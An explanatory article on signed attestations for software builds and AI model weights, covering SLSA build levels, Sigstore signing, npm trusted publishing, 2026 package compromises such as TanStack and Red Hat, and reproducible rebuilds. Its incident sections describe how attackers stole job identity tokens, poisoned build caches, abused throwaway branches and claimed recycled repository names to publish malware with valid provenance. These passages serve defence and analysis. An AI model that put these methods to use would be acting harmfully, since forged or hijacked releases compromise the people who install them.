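# Self-issued and third-party attestation of software builds and AI models

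## Attestations, provenance and who issues them

An attestation is a signed statement that ties a claim to a particular file or set of files. The claim can be about nearly anything, such as which source code went into a program, which service compiled it, who reviewed it, or whether it passed a test. Software projects issue attestations because their code passes through several systems on its way to a user (a source repository, a build service, a package registry, perhaps a mirror), and an attacker who compromises any of them can alter it. AI models reach users in much the same way, and researchers have begun to propose attestations for them too.

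"Attestation" means different things in secure hardware, product standards and software. Makers of secure hardware use it to mean that a processor signs a measurement of the code it is running. In product standards, an attestation is a formal statement that a product meets its requirements, with or without cryptography. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for keeping records of signed statements, gives both definitions and suggests qualifying the word. SLSA's *Software attestations*, a guide by the industry project Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines a software attestation as an authenticated statement about one or more artifacts. An artifact is the file or set of files that the statement describes.

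Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a language model, the billions of numbers produced by training, along with a small signed file. The file contains three claims: that certain named code and data produced the weights, that training used a stated amount of computing power, and that these same weights went through safety testing. A hospital wants to run the model, and a regulator wants to know whether the training run was large enough to trigger a reporting duty. Both are relying parties, meaning that they base a decision on the file.

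Such a file is plausible. The position paper *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what one could contain: dataset identifiers and versions, training scripts, random seeds, the type of accelerator chip, start and end times, and a summary of evaluations. The list does not include the total amount of computation, which the invented laboratory promises to report. Most of this is provenance, the record of where an artifact came from: its source, its inputs, and the process and machine that made it. An early version of SLSA's provenance format describes provenance as a claim that readers trust the builder to have recorded faithfully, and they still need that trust when the claim is signed.

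### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short, fixed-length string that can stand in for a file of any size, including a full set of model weights. It is computed with a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing one bit in several hundred gigabytes of weights gives a digest that looks unrelated to the original. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file match a given SHA-256 digest, and guessing would take around $2^{256}$ attempts.

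An outsider who wants to substitute other weights must find a file that matches an existing digest. A dishonest laboratory has an easier task because it can prepare both files itself and search for any pair with the same digest. For SHA-256, this takes around $2^{128}$ attempts, which is still infeasible. Researchers have produced such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a relying party should check which function produced a digest.

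A public-key signature uses two linked keys. The laboratory keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can run a check that succeeds only if the private key made that signature for exactly that message.

In the laboratory's file the message has two parts, which SLSA calls the subject (which artifact) and the predicate (what the statement claims about it). Write $w$ for the weights and $H$ for the hash function. The laboratory signs

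$$m = (H(w),\ \text{claims}).$$

A hospital that has downloaded weights $w'$ computes $H(w')$, compares it with the digest in $m$, and verifies the signature on $m$ with the laboratory's public key. If either check fails, it should throw the download away.

The older practice was to sign the file directly. That signature conveys a single bit of information, and the parties have to agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we made this" or "this is fit for use". Each additional meaning requires another set of keys. An attestation states the claim explicitly, and its signature, according to SLSA, "only denotes who created the attestation".

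### Unchanged, signed, true

The hospital has three questions. Are these the bytes that the statement is about? Who signed the statement? Is the statement true?

The digest and the signature together show that the bytes have not changed since the signing. If somebody swapped the weights before then, the laboratory signed the wrong file and every check still passes. The checks also identify the key that made the signature, but the hospital has to learn from another source that the key belongs to the laboratory, and it has to assume that nobody stole it. Neither check tests whether the laboratory's claims are true, so the verification would give the same result if the laboratory had used three times the computing power it recorded.

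Attackers have already obtained valid attestations for malicious packages. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 84 package artifacts of TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries. According to the reconstruction in SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), they ran their own code inside the project's release process, took from memory the token that identifies the process to the signing service, and used it to get attestations that named the right repository and release workflow. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) described a similar result in the AsyncAPI project, where packages built from unauthorised source commits had valid provenance signatures.

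In the TanStack case, every field of the attestations was accurate. According to SLSA, they recorded what the build platform (the service that turns source code into an artifact) observed, but someone else's code was running in the platform at the time. No field covered what users wanted to know, which was whether the packages contained what the maintainers meant to release. A relying party can therefore verify the bytes and the signer, receive a true statement, and still install malware. *Artifact attestations*, GitHub's guide to its signed build records, warns that the records are "not a guarantee that an artifact is secure" and that generating them brings no security benefit unless somebody verifies them.

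### Who signed, and whose observation it was

A signature cannot establish that a statement is true, so the relying party has to ask what else supports it. Two questions matter most: whether the signer is the party whose conduct the statement describes, and whose observation the statement is based on.

Product standards have long had terms for who signs an attestation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an activity as first-party when the provider of the thing being assessed performs it, and as third-party when whoever performs it is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing. A first-party attestation is a declaration, and a third-party attestation is usually a certification. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. ISO/IEC puts purchasers and regulators, who do have a user's interest, in a separate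 second-party class. The distinction that matters for signed files is control by the described party, so "third-party attestation" can cover a regulator's signature as well as an independent auditor's. An attestation is self-issued when the party it describes signs it or controls the process that produces it.

An outside signer that the laboratory does not control may still lack impartiality, which ISO/IEC defines separately as objectivity about the outcome. Objectivity can mean freedom from conflicts of interest, so an auditor who takes no orders from the laboratory but hopes for next year's contract may well not be impartial.

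The party that signs an attestation can be different from the one that gathered the evidence for it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, separates gathering evidence through testing, inspection or audit from the attestation based on it. A manufacturer may sign its own declaration based on an independent laboratory's test reports, and an outside party sometimes attests to numbers supplied by the party it is vouching for.

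| | The evidence comes from the laboratory | The evidence comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **The laboratory signs** | It signs a compute total that it read off its own cluster's logs. | It signs a declaration that the weights passed a safety test, relying on the report of an independent tester. |
| **An outside party signs** | An auditor signs the compute total after checking a spreadsheet that the laboratory supplied. | An evaluator computes the digest of the weights, runs its own tests on them, and signs the digest and the results together. |

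The auditor with the spreadsheet is easy to confuse with the evaluator. The auditor can catch arithmetic errors and contradictory figures, and it stakes some reputation on the result, but it cannot catch a training run that the laboratory left out. The declaration that relies on an independent tester may be stronger, provided the hospital can get the report from the tester and the report identifies the weights by their digest. Without the digest, the laboratory could attach a genuine report about another version of the model.

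A single signature can also cover both kinds of evidence. A build platform signs the whole provenance record, but SLSA allows its customer to supply some of the fields, including the digests of the output files and, at one of SLSA's lower assurance levels, the list of dependencies. The platform therefore observed only some of what it signed and relied on the customer for the rest. A careful relying party checks the source of each claim rather than grading the file as a whole.

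### The possible issuers

The producer, here the laboratory, is the obvious issuer. It can attest to everything, including which data it discarded and which test results it chose not to report. Its statements are hard to check because nobody else saw some of what they cover.

A build platform's attestation can list what the platform fetched, which settings it received and what it produced. The platform counts as an outside party only if someone other than the developer runs it. When a small software project builds on a large company's service, the company is a separate party with its own reputation, even though the project still decides what steps run there. SLSA's definition of a build platform also covers an individual's own workstation, so a platform's signature can be self-issued, as it is when a laboratory trains a model on its own cluster.

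A rebuilder is an independent party that builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the original. Its evidence is firsthand, and an attacker who compromises the original build platform does not automatically compromise the rebuilder's. Rebuilding is far more practical for programs that compile in minutes than for a model that took months to train.

Birkholz and colleagues write that an issuer can be an artifact's owner or author, or an independent party such as an auditor, reviewer or endorser. Their standard treats statements from all of them in the same way. Depending on its access, an auditor may see a cluster's raw records or only a spreadsheet, and a relying party cannot tell from the statement's format how thoroughly the auditor checked.

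Some processors can sign a statement of what code they are running, using a key that the hardware maker vouches for. The maker's role is unusual because it guarantees that the key is in a genuine chip but never sees the training run. The chip observes the run from inside the laboratory's own building, so the statement's value as outside evidence depends on how well the chip resists tampering by its owner.

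### Two adversaries

How much a relying party can trust a self-issued statement depends on which adversary it is worried about. A tamperer is an outsider, or a rogue employee acting against the producer, who alters an honest producer's artifact. Against a tamperer, the laboratory and the hospital want the same thing, and the laboratory's own signature is excellent evidence because the laboratory knows which weights it meant to publish. A misstating producer is a laboratory that uses its own key to sign a statement it knows to be false, so the signature comes from the adversary.

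Most software tools were designed to guard against tampering. SLSA's list of supply-chain threats has nine lettered entries, each with an example. In one example, attackers broke into the build platform of SolarWinds, a maker of network software. In another, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to Codecov, a code-testing service. Only one entry concerns a producer that deceives its own users, and its example is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. By SLSA's own account, the scheme may help a little with this threat in open-source software, by forcing the bad behaviour into public source code where somebody could find it, but it offers no solution for closed-source software. Model weights look more like closed-source software even when a laboratory publishes them, because nobody can spot a malicious purpose by reading the numbers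 the way a programmer can by reading source code.

Tan and colleagues' proposal for AI models has the same focus. It is meant to guard against compromised dependencies, malicious files on model-sharing sites, forged provenance and models with hidden backdoors. Before anyone uses an artifact, a gate checks its signatures and scans its files, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. If a laboratory properly signed a false compute total, the total would pass the signature check, and nothing in the files would cause the scan to flag it.

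A regulator has to consider false statements by the producer as well as tampering by others. The producer signs the compute figure and is also bound by the rule, so a figure above the threshold may bring it duties or delays. Regulators of ordinary products have long dealt with this problem. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own declaration is generally used where a failure to conform would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can take the product off the market. Published model weights are hard to take off the market because a recall cannot reach the copies people have already made. If the possible harm is also large, the case for self-declaration depends on penalties, which deter only producers who expect to be caught.

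Signing helps with this, up to a point. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency, meaning the recording of signed statements where others can inspect them, "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". Once the laboratory has signed a compute total for a given digest and an outsider holds a copy, the laboratory cannot easily claim later that it reported a different number. But showing that the number was wrong still requires evidence that the laboratory did not supply.

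## Signed build records and what they depend on

The hospital needs more than the weights. It also needs a program that loads them and answers requests, and many build platforms already sign records for ordinary programs. Suppose the laboratory publishes such a program, called model-server, and builds it on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. The build record follows in-toto, an open-source format for statements about software. Abbreviated, and with its long identifiers put into words, it looks like this:

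```
_type:          in-toto statement, version 1
subject:        model-server-2.1.tar.gz, sha256 9f2c...
predicateType:  SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType:             GitHub Actions workflow
    externalParameters:    repository lab/model-server, branch main,
                           workflow file "release"
    internalParameters:    triggered by a push
    resolvedDependencies:  lab/model-server at commit 7fd1...
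  runDetails:
    builder:               GitHub-hosted runner
    metadata:              run 4821, started 14:02, finished 14:09
```

### The fields and the envelope

The subject lists the output files with their digests. The predicate type specifies how a program should read everything below it. The type's version number changes only when the format changes incompatibly, so it is still 1, although VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* notes that SLSA's documentation has reached 1.2.

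The build definition covers the inputs. The build type identifies the template, or general procedure, that the platform followed. External parameters are the settings that someone outside the platform could choose. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so a relying party has to check them. The platform sets the internal parameters itself, so a relying party that trusts the platform doesn't need to check them, though they help with debugging and repeating the build.

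Resolved dependencies are the files that the build fetched. Listing them is useful because a branch name such as "main" can refer to different code from one day to the next, while a commit digest identifies the exact version. The list may omit a library that the build used, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest build level.

The run details identify the builder and the run. The builder's identifier stands for everything the reader has to trust for the record to be accurate, which in SLSA's definition includes the hardware and the people who operate the service. The record has no field for the publisher, so SignPath, a company that signs software, advises users of commercial programs to rely on an ordinary code signature to identify the publisher. For open-source programs, users can compare the repository with the one they expected.

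Anyone could type such a record, so the platform puts it in a signed envelope. The usual format is DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which has three fields: the payload (the statement itself, encoded as text), the payload type and a list of signatures. Write $t$ for the type, $b$ for the payload and $\Vert$ for joining two strings with a space. The signer signs

$$\texttt{DSSEv1} \,\Vert\, \mathrm{len}(t) \,\Vert\, t \,\Vert\, \mathrm{len}(b) \,\Vert\, b.$$

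The lengths leave only one way to split the string, so an attacker cannot shift text from the payload into the type. Signing the type also prevents an attacker from presenting a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another. Because the signature covers exact bytes, a verifier can check it before parsing the contents, which is safer than first parsing a file that may come from an attacker.

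### Signing with a key that lasts minutes

A project that keeps a signing key for years has to guard it for years, and a thief who copies it can sign from anywhere without anyone noticing. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this with what it calls keyless signing. The name is misleading, because the method does use a key, but only briefly:

1. The build platform gives the running job an identity token. This is a short message, signed by the platform, that lists the repository, the workflow file (the script that defines the job), the branch and the commit.
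2. The job generates a fresh key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the platform's signature on the token. It then issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to that workflow.
4. The job signs the envelope, attaches the certificate and discards the private key.

A hospital that checks the record a year later will find that the certificate has expired. It needs evidence that the record was signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, which usually comes from an entry in a public log.

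No key is left to steal after the job ends, but while the job is running, anyone who obtains its identity token can ask Fulcio for a certificate in the workflow's name. The signature is therefore only as trustworthy as the platform's control over what runs inside the job.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts the same kind of token for uploading releases. This is called trusted publishing, and npm made it generally available in July 2025. A maintainer registers the repository and workflow that may publish a package, which Datadog Security Labs describe as a policy on who may publish what and from where. When the workflow runs, npm exchanges its token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. Maintainers no longer have to store a long-lived password, but code that can reach the token may be able to publish a package and also sign its build record.

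### Checking a record

To verify model-server, the hospital would do the following:

1. Compute the digest of the downloaded file.
2. Check that the certificate leads back to Fulcio's root certificate, obtained beforehand, and that the signature dates from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.
3. Check the envelope's signature with the public key in the certificate.
4. Open the statement, confirm the predicate type, and find the computed digest among the subjects.
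5. Check that this signer may vouch for this builder. GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions, for instance, but not for Google's build service.
6. Compare the builder, the source repository and the external parameters with what was expected, and reject anything unfamiliar.

A tool can do the first five steps for any package with the same few settings. People often skip the sixth because the file does not contain the expected values, which have to come from the project's documentation, its earlier releases or a rule that the registry enforces. SLSA calls for producers to follow a consistent build process partly so that outsiders can learn what a normal build looks like.

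An attack on Red Hat, which makes business software based on Linux, shows what can happen when nobody makes the comparison. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a credential-stealing worm inside. npm checked the workflow's filename but accepted that filename on any branch, according to *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, Proulx's (2026) analysis for the security firm BoostSecurity. The attacker put a counterfeit workflow on a throwaway branch without touching the protected main branch.

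Those packages had valid provenance, which recorded the throwaway branch. A rule that accepted releases only from the usual branch would probably have blocked them all.

### Whom one trusts at each level

SLSA grades builds from 0 to 3. Its *Build* page defines the grades as lists of requirements, but they are easier to compare by who could deceive the user at each grade.

Level 0 has no requirements, so the user has to trust everyone who handled the code or the finished file. At Level 1 a provenance record exists, but it may be incomplete or unsigned, and SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". The user still has to trust the same people, but the record makes mistakes easier to catch, such as a release built from a commit that is missing from the official repository.

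At Level 2, a hosted platform generates the record and signs it, so nobody can alter the file after the build without causing a check to fail. But the build steps still run in an environment that the project's developers control, so the user has to trust every developer who can influence it. According to SLSA, an attack at this level may be easy to carry out, but the level should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

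Level 3 requires the platform to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep signing secrets away from steps developers define. The external parameters must also be complete, so outsiders have no other way to affect the build. The user then trusts the platform, and forging a record requires an exploit that is beyond most attackers.

On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by handing its build to a shared workflow that someone else wrote. Users of the project therefore also trust whoever controls that workflow. In SLSA's words, "the trust root moves rather than disappears". A draft SLSA track for build environments would also let outsiders check parts of the platform, starting with the system image the build runs on.

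The provenance format has no standard field for the SLSA level. A relying party infers it from the builder's identifier, which should lead to documentation stating the level the platform claims. SLSA suggests that a security engineer examine the platform once and then trust its signing key up to a given level for everything it builds. This saves a lot of work, but a user who skips the examination relies on the platform's own claim.

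A level also does not show who owns the platform. Companies can use the scheme entirely in-house, and SLSA describes this as the easiest case because no organisation has to trust another. A laboratory could run a Level 3 platform on its own machines. Its developers would then find it very hard to forge a record, but the attestation would still be self-issued.

The build levels also do not cover how the source code was produced. SLSA's early drafts covered source code, version 1.0 dropped it, and version 1.2 restored it as a separate Source Track. Its attestations record whether branch protections were active for a commit, whether the required reviews took place, and which accounts took part. Level 2 of the track focuses on history and provenance, and Level 3 on technical controls that the source system enforces continuously. Users benefit only if their policy requires source attestations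 as well as build provenance.

### The TanStack compromise

In May 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes (19:20 to 19:26 UTC). According to the copy of the security advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database (*GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx*, 2026), npm accepted the versions through the project's own trusted-publishing registration, and nobody had modified the release workflow. The malware collected passwords and access keys from machines that installed the packages, then used those credentials to infect other packages.

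These packages would have passed all six checks, even the comparison with expected values, because the builder and the branch were also the usual ones. The rule that might have stopped the Red Hat packages would not have stopped these.

SLSA attributes the attack to three missing forms of isolation, all of which it requires at Level 3:

- **Caches.** One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. A job that ran an outsider's code shared a cache with TanStack's release job.
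- **Secrets.** A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, including what it signs with. Code inside the release job could reach the job's identity token.
- **Persistence.** One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later one. The attackers' code carried over through the shared cache.

The cache and persistence failures were the same weakness in this case. Even if the token had been protected, the release job could still have built packages from the poisoned cache, and the platform would have signed accurate records of malicious files. Keyless signing did not help because the attackers were inside the job while its token was valid, so they did not need a stored key.

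On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and several other accounts repeated the claim. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a platform meeting the Level 3 requirements would have blocked this route of attack.

SLSA has an obvious interest in this reading, but its written requirements support it. The records listed the builder only as a GitHub-hosted runner. In an older description of SLSA's own Level 3 tools for GitHub, the builder identifier points to a particular version of a shared workflow. A user who knew this difference could also have seen that these were not Level 3 records.

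SLSA's second claim is weaker than it sounds because Level 3 forbids cache poisoning, so any platform on which this attack worked fails Level 3 by definition. Users need to know whether platforms that claim Level 3 actually keep builds separate, and the TanStack attack provides no evidence about that. Level 3 also doesn't cover how the attack began. An unsafe workflow setting let an outsider's code run with the repository's privileges, and such settings are outside SLSA's scope.

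The best warning sign was in GitHub's job history, where both runs that published malicious packages had the status "failure". The malware had accidentally broken the project's tests, but the packages were already on npm by the time the runs failed. Standard provenance tools do not check that status. SLSA estimates that an alert on releases from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

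Outside researchers noticed the compromise after about 20 minutes. TanStack learned of it from them rather than from its own monitoring, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, a summary of the project's postmortem. The project also acknowledged that the malware could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the tests had not failed.

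### A name that changed owners

Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* describes Bloom Security researchers' findings on SlugFest, a flaw disclosed in October 2026. npm had recorded each trusted repository by its name, the owner-and-project label that GitHub calls a slug. If a maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become free, and a stranger who registered it could publish the package without a stolen credential or code inside somebody else's build.

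GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them. Bloom tested the attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. GitHub retires the names of some popular repositories, and Bloom says it counted only names that a stranger could still claim. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

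A release made this way would carry valid provenance for the stranger's repository. A user who expected the project's new repository name would notice the mismatch, but a user whose notes still contained the old name would see a match. Either user could tell the two repositories apart by their permanent numbers. npm's build records include these numbers among the internal parameters, which relying parties are told they need not check.

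BoostSecurity credits Tal Skverer with first disclosing the danger of recycled names in February 2025. Bloom reported its findings on 6 June 2026. GitHub confirmed them three days later and announced a fix on 2 October. A new registration now expires after 48 hours unless somebody publishes through it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement to Help Net Security, GitHub did not make clear whether this also protects packages that had published before the change. Bloom says that npm's arrangement with GitLab, a rival of GitHub, has the same weakness.

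### Accurate records of malicious source

SLSA's build isolation offers no protection when the attacker can change the source code. On 4 August 2026, somebody took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with roughly 127 million downloads a week. The intruder added malicious code to the main branch and made a release. The project's real workflow built the release, and GitHub Actions signed accurate provenance for it.

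In a column for SC Media, Brad LaPorte, marketing chief of the security vendor Morphisec, puts the spread at more than 1,280 packages within hours. The number deserves some caution because he gives no source for it and his company sells a product for the problem he describes. His account of the provenance fits what happened elsewhere.

A smaller case is better documented. On 9 September 2026, an intruder spent 105 minutes in the maintainer account of the npm package dforge-mcp. The intruder changed the release workflow to publish without anyone's approval, according to an analysis by the security company CloudSEK reported in Infosecurity Magazine. The first malicious release was broken. The second contained GHAPPIER, a program that fetches further malware, and remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes.

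CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub, npm or any package. It described every step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key", though it could not establish how the intruder got access. Because the registry trusted the workflow, anyone with permission to change the code could also publish.

A Level 3 platform would have built the same code and signed an equally accurate record. The Source Track addresses the problem more directly, since a policy requiring a second person's review would have forced the intruder to compromise another account or deceive a reviewer. But many packages have only one maintainer and cannot meet such a rule without finding a reviewer.

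The provenance was still useful afterwards, because the signed record of the GHAPPIER release remains in Sigstore's public log and identifies exactly which commit by the intruder investigators need to examine. CloudSEK also recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In this case, the alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended.

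### What each level proves

The table assumes that a relying party has completed all six checks and that the platform really meets the level it claims.

| Build level | What the record establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing, since no record need exist. | Anything. |
| **1** | Somebody supplied an account of how the build went. | The account may be false, and an unsigned one may not even come from the producer. |
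| **2** | A hosted platform signed a record of a build from the stated source, and the file has not changed since. | Someone may have interfered with the build while it ran, as at TanStack. |
| **3** | The stated source and settings produced the file, and no other build or outsider interfered, unless somebody broke the platform itself. | The source may be malicious, as with keyv and GHAPPIER. |

A program's level does not depend on the levels of the libraries it includes, so a Level 3 program can contain a Level 0 library. A user who wants assurance about the libraries has to check each one separately, and the provenance may not list them all.

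These levels give the hospital some protection against a dishonest laboratory if someone else runs the platform. If GitHub runs a Level 3 build of model-server, the laboratory cannot easily make the record point to a harmless repository when the program came from another one. The record is then third-party evidence, but only of which repository the program came from. The hospital, or an expert it hires, can then check the source code for anything suspicious.

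If the laboratory builds model-server on its own platform from private code, the hospital has no comparable check and has only the laboratory's word that the program was built from that code.

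## Independent rebuilds as outside evidence

If the laboratory publishes the source code of model-server, the hospital has another way to check where the program came from. If a rebuilder gets a file with the same digest as the published program, then that source produces the published program, whoever built it. A laboratory that keeps its code private could still show it to an outside rebuilder in confidence.

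The method needs a reproducible build, which Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, defines as one where any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. Levsen works on the Reproducible Builds project, which members of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, launched in 2015.

### Why two honest builds differ

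Two people who build the same source often get different bytes. *Kettle* (2026), a paper on attested builds, blames timestamps, file paths, inconsistent ordering and files that depend on the state of the machine. Most of the causes have a known remedy:

| Cause | What happens | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Compilers and archive tools write the current time into their output. | Set a fixed date, usually through a variable named SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which many tools read instead of the clock. |
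| File order | Disks list files in no guaranteed order, and archive tools may keep the order they receive. | Sort the files first, with a fixed language setting because sorting rules vary by language. |
| Compression | Different versions or settings of a tool pack the same contents into different bytes. | Fix the version and settings, or compare the unpacked contents. |
| File paths | Debugging information includes the folder where the build ran. | Have the compiler substitute a standard path. |
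| Parallel work | The number of processor cores affects the order in which pieces finish. | Fix the number of parallel jobs, or sort the pieces afterwards. |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler or code generator produces different output. | Record the exact versions and install them again. |

Levsen's list of common causes of mismatched rebuilds starts with "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps". In the package registries for programming languages, tool versions cause more mismatches than timestamps do. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026), Solarin, Kalu and colleagues examined 134 packages whose rebuilds did not match exactly and identified 185 causes. Differences in tool or library versions accounted for 47 of these and timestamps for 18. Another 66 arose because the project's release workflow had changed the source or generated extra files.

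Debian avoids much of this because its own machines build the packages and record the build environment. npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, accept finished files that maintainers may have built anywhere.

In tests by Solarin and colleagues, signed build records did little to help independent rebuilds. When they rebuilt the same packages with and without the commit named in the provenance, the share they could verify changed by −0.9 to +3.6 percentage points, depending on the registry. The provenance identified the source but not the tool versions. Rerunning the projects' own release workflows improved the result for only 5 of 210 packages.

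The commit named in the provenance can also be the wrong one. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes the Python package freezegun, whose release workflow started from one commit and then made another to update the version number. The provenance named the first, so a tool that relied on it built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2.

Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. The researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A hospital that wants a rebuild as evidence should therefore arrange it when the program is released.

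### How OSS Rebuild works

Google's OSS Rebuild produces outside evidence for packages whose maintainers have done nothing to make rebuilding easy. It works in five steps:

1. Infer a build definition. The software examines the package's metadata and published files to work out which repository, commit, tools and commands probably produced it.
2. Rebuild the package from that definition in an isolated environment.
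3. Normalise the rebuilt file and the published one, which means rewriting details such as timestamps, file order and compression to standard values.
4. Compare the two normalised files.
5. Publish the result if they match, as two signed statements. The rebuild attestation covers the file that Google built and includes the build instructions, so anyone can repeat them. The equivalence attestation identifies the registry's file by its digest and links it to Google's.

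Google needs the equivalence attestation because the file it rebuilds often has a different digest from the one users download. OSS Rebuild counts a rebuild as successful if the two files are semantically identical, meaning that the remaining differences should not affect what the package does (Wheeler, 2025).

Maintainers do not have to change anything. Matthew Suozzo, who works on the project at Google, said at FOSDEM in 2026 that they could even release a package from a laptop and still have an attestation from a trusted builder. Google's attestation may then be the only evidence about the build that did not come from the maintainer.

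Coverage is still limited. When OSS Rebuild launched in July 2025, Willison (*Introducing OSS Rebuild*, 2025) counted attestations for 5,028 packages on PyPI, 2,437 on crates.io (the registry for the Rust language) and 2,048 on npm. Suozzo said it had since added Ruby and Debian packages, but its own description lists only the original three registries. According to that description, the project rebuilds only the most popular packages in each.

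Outside researchers have run Google's OSS Rebuild themselves. Dietrich and White tried it on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages. It produced a file for 56.5% of them, and 19.1% of those files were identical to the published ones. Solarin and colleagues tried 600 widely used packages from three registries. OSS Rebuild verified 26% and their own tool verified 55%, but they ran only one version of OSS Rebuild and acknowledge that more expertise in configuring it might have improved its result.

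Dietrich and White left out 1,731 releases with compiled components because OSS Rebuild does not build them. This is a serious gap for model-server, since programs that run AI models usually depend on compiled libraries for fast arithmetic.

### What semantic equivalence gives up

To check bit-for-bit identity, the hospital compares two digests, which will differ if the file has changed at all. Checking semantic equivalence requires someone to write rules about which differences to ignore, and the hospital has to trust those rules or examine them itself.

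Solarin and colleagues distinguish several degrees of similarity between packages. The strictest is full identity. Below that, two packages contain identical files but an archive tool packed them differently. A looser match also ignores a fixed list of material that should not run, such as documentation and generated metadata. They treat such a match as evidence that the package came from the source, but not as proof that every ignored difference is harmless. They did not test whether two different programs behave alike, because no available analysis can reliably settle that for arbitrary packages.

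Dietrich and White's own comparison tool, daleq4py, accepted 78.9% of the OSS Rebuild results whose source files matched the published package. Its rules ignore details such as code comments and the name of the build tool, if that tool is on a trusted list. daleq4py records which rules it applied, so an engineer can review its decision. Dietrich and White argue that the rules discard nothing that affects behaviour, but they base this on careful reading, not a machine-checked proof.

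A mistake in the comparison rules could matter because a program can read its own metadata while it runs. An attacker might hide a trigger in a field that those rules ignore, although the code that responds to the trigger would still have to be in the source.

Requiring rebuilds to be identical also has a drawback. In Dietrich and White's test, that requirement would have raised an alarm for about four in five of OSS Rebuild's completed builds, and engineers who receive that many false alarms stop reading them. Checking for equivalence is a sensible compromise when scanning thousands of packages, but for a single important program, the hospital would do better to ask the laboratory to make the build reproducible.

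### Debian's rebuilders

Debian holds its packages to the stricter standard. Its service reproduce.debian.net rebuilds each package that Debian distributes, using the saved description to recreate the original environment, and compares the result byte for byte with the distributed version.

On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported that the service had reproduced 97.2% of packages for ordinary PCs in forky, the release in preparation, along with 97.7% for 64-bit ARM processors and 91.1% for one type of IBM processor. In trixie, the current stable release, the rate for PCs was 95.6%. The rate for trixie's security updates was lower, at 82.7%, though the failures came from only 15 source packages.

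These figures come from a fairly easy test, since the rebuilder copies the original conditions. Debian also runs a stress test that varies those conditions. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team argues that the easier test is the one that matters to users, because it covers the files they install.

The same week, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from testing, the staging area for the next release, if rebuilders cannot reproduce them. It also blocks existing packages that have stopped being reproducible. In a follow-up, Gevers invited maintainers to request exceptions. Packages that were already failing can stay for now.

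Levsen counted five or six Debian installations of rebuilderd, the software behind the service, and asked for more volunteers to run it. He wrote on one of his slides, "Because do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

### When agreement is evidence

More rebuilders help only if an attacker would have to compromise them separately. Suppose that the published file is malicious. Let $p$ be the chance that an attacker has compromised any one rebuilder so that it confirms the file, and $q$ the chance that the attacker has compromised something that all of them use. The chance that all $k$ rebuilders confirm the malicious file is

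$$q + (1-q)\,p^k.$$

With invented values of 5% for $p$ and 1% for $q$, one rebuilder would confirm it about 6% of the time, and all three of three rebuilders would confirm it about 1% of the time. Going from three rebuilders to ten would make almost no difference, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared component.

An operator who runs three rebuilders can falsify all three results. Rebuilders that share a cache can all use the same poisoned file. If they download a library from one mirror and an attacker has altered the copy there, they will all build the alteration into the program. Separate operators, caches and mirrors reduce these risks without affecting the comparison, as long as the inputs are the same.

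A shared compiler is harder to avoid. Different compilers normally produce different bytes, so Debian's rebuilders install the compiler version that Debian used. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about Debian's build machines but little evidence about the compiler. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) warns that independent rebuilders with the same compromised compiler can all reproduce the same malicious program.

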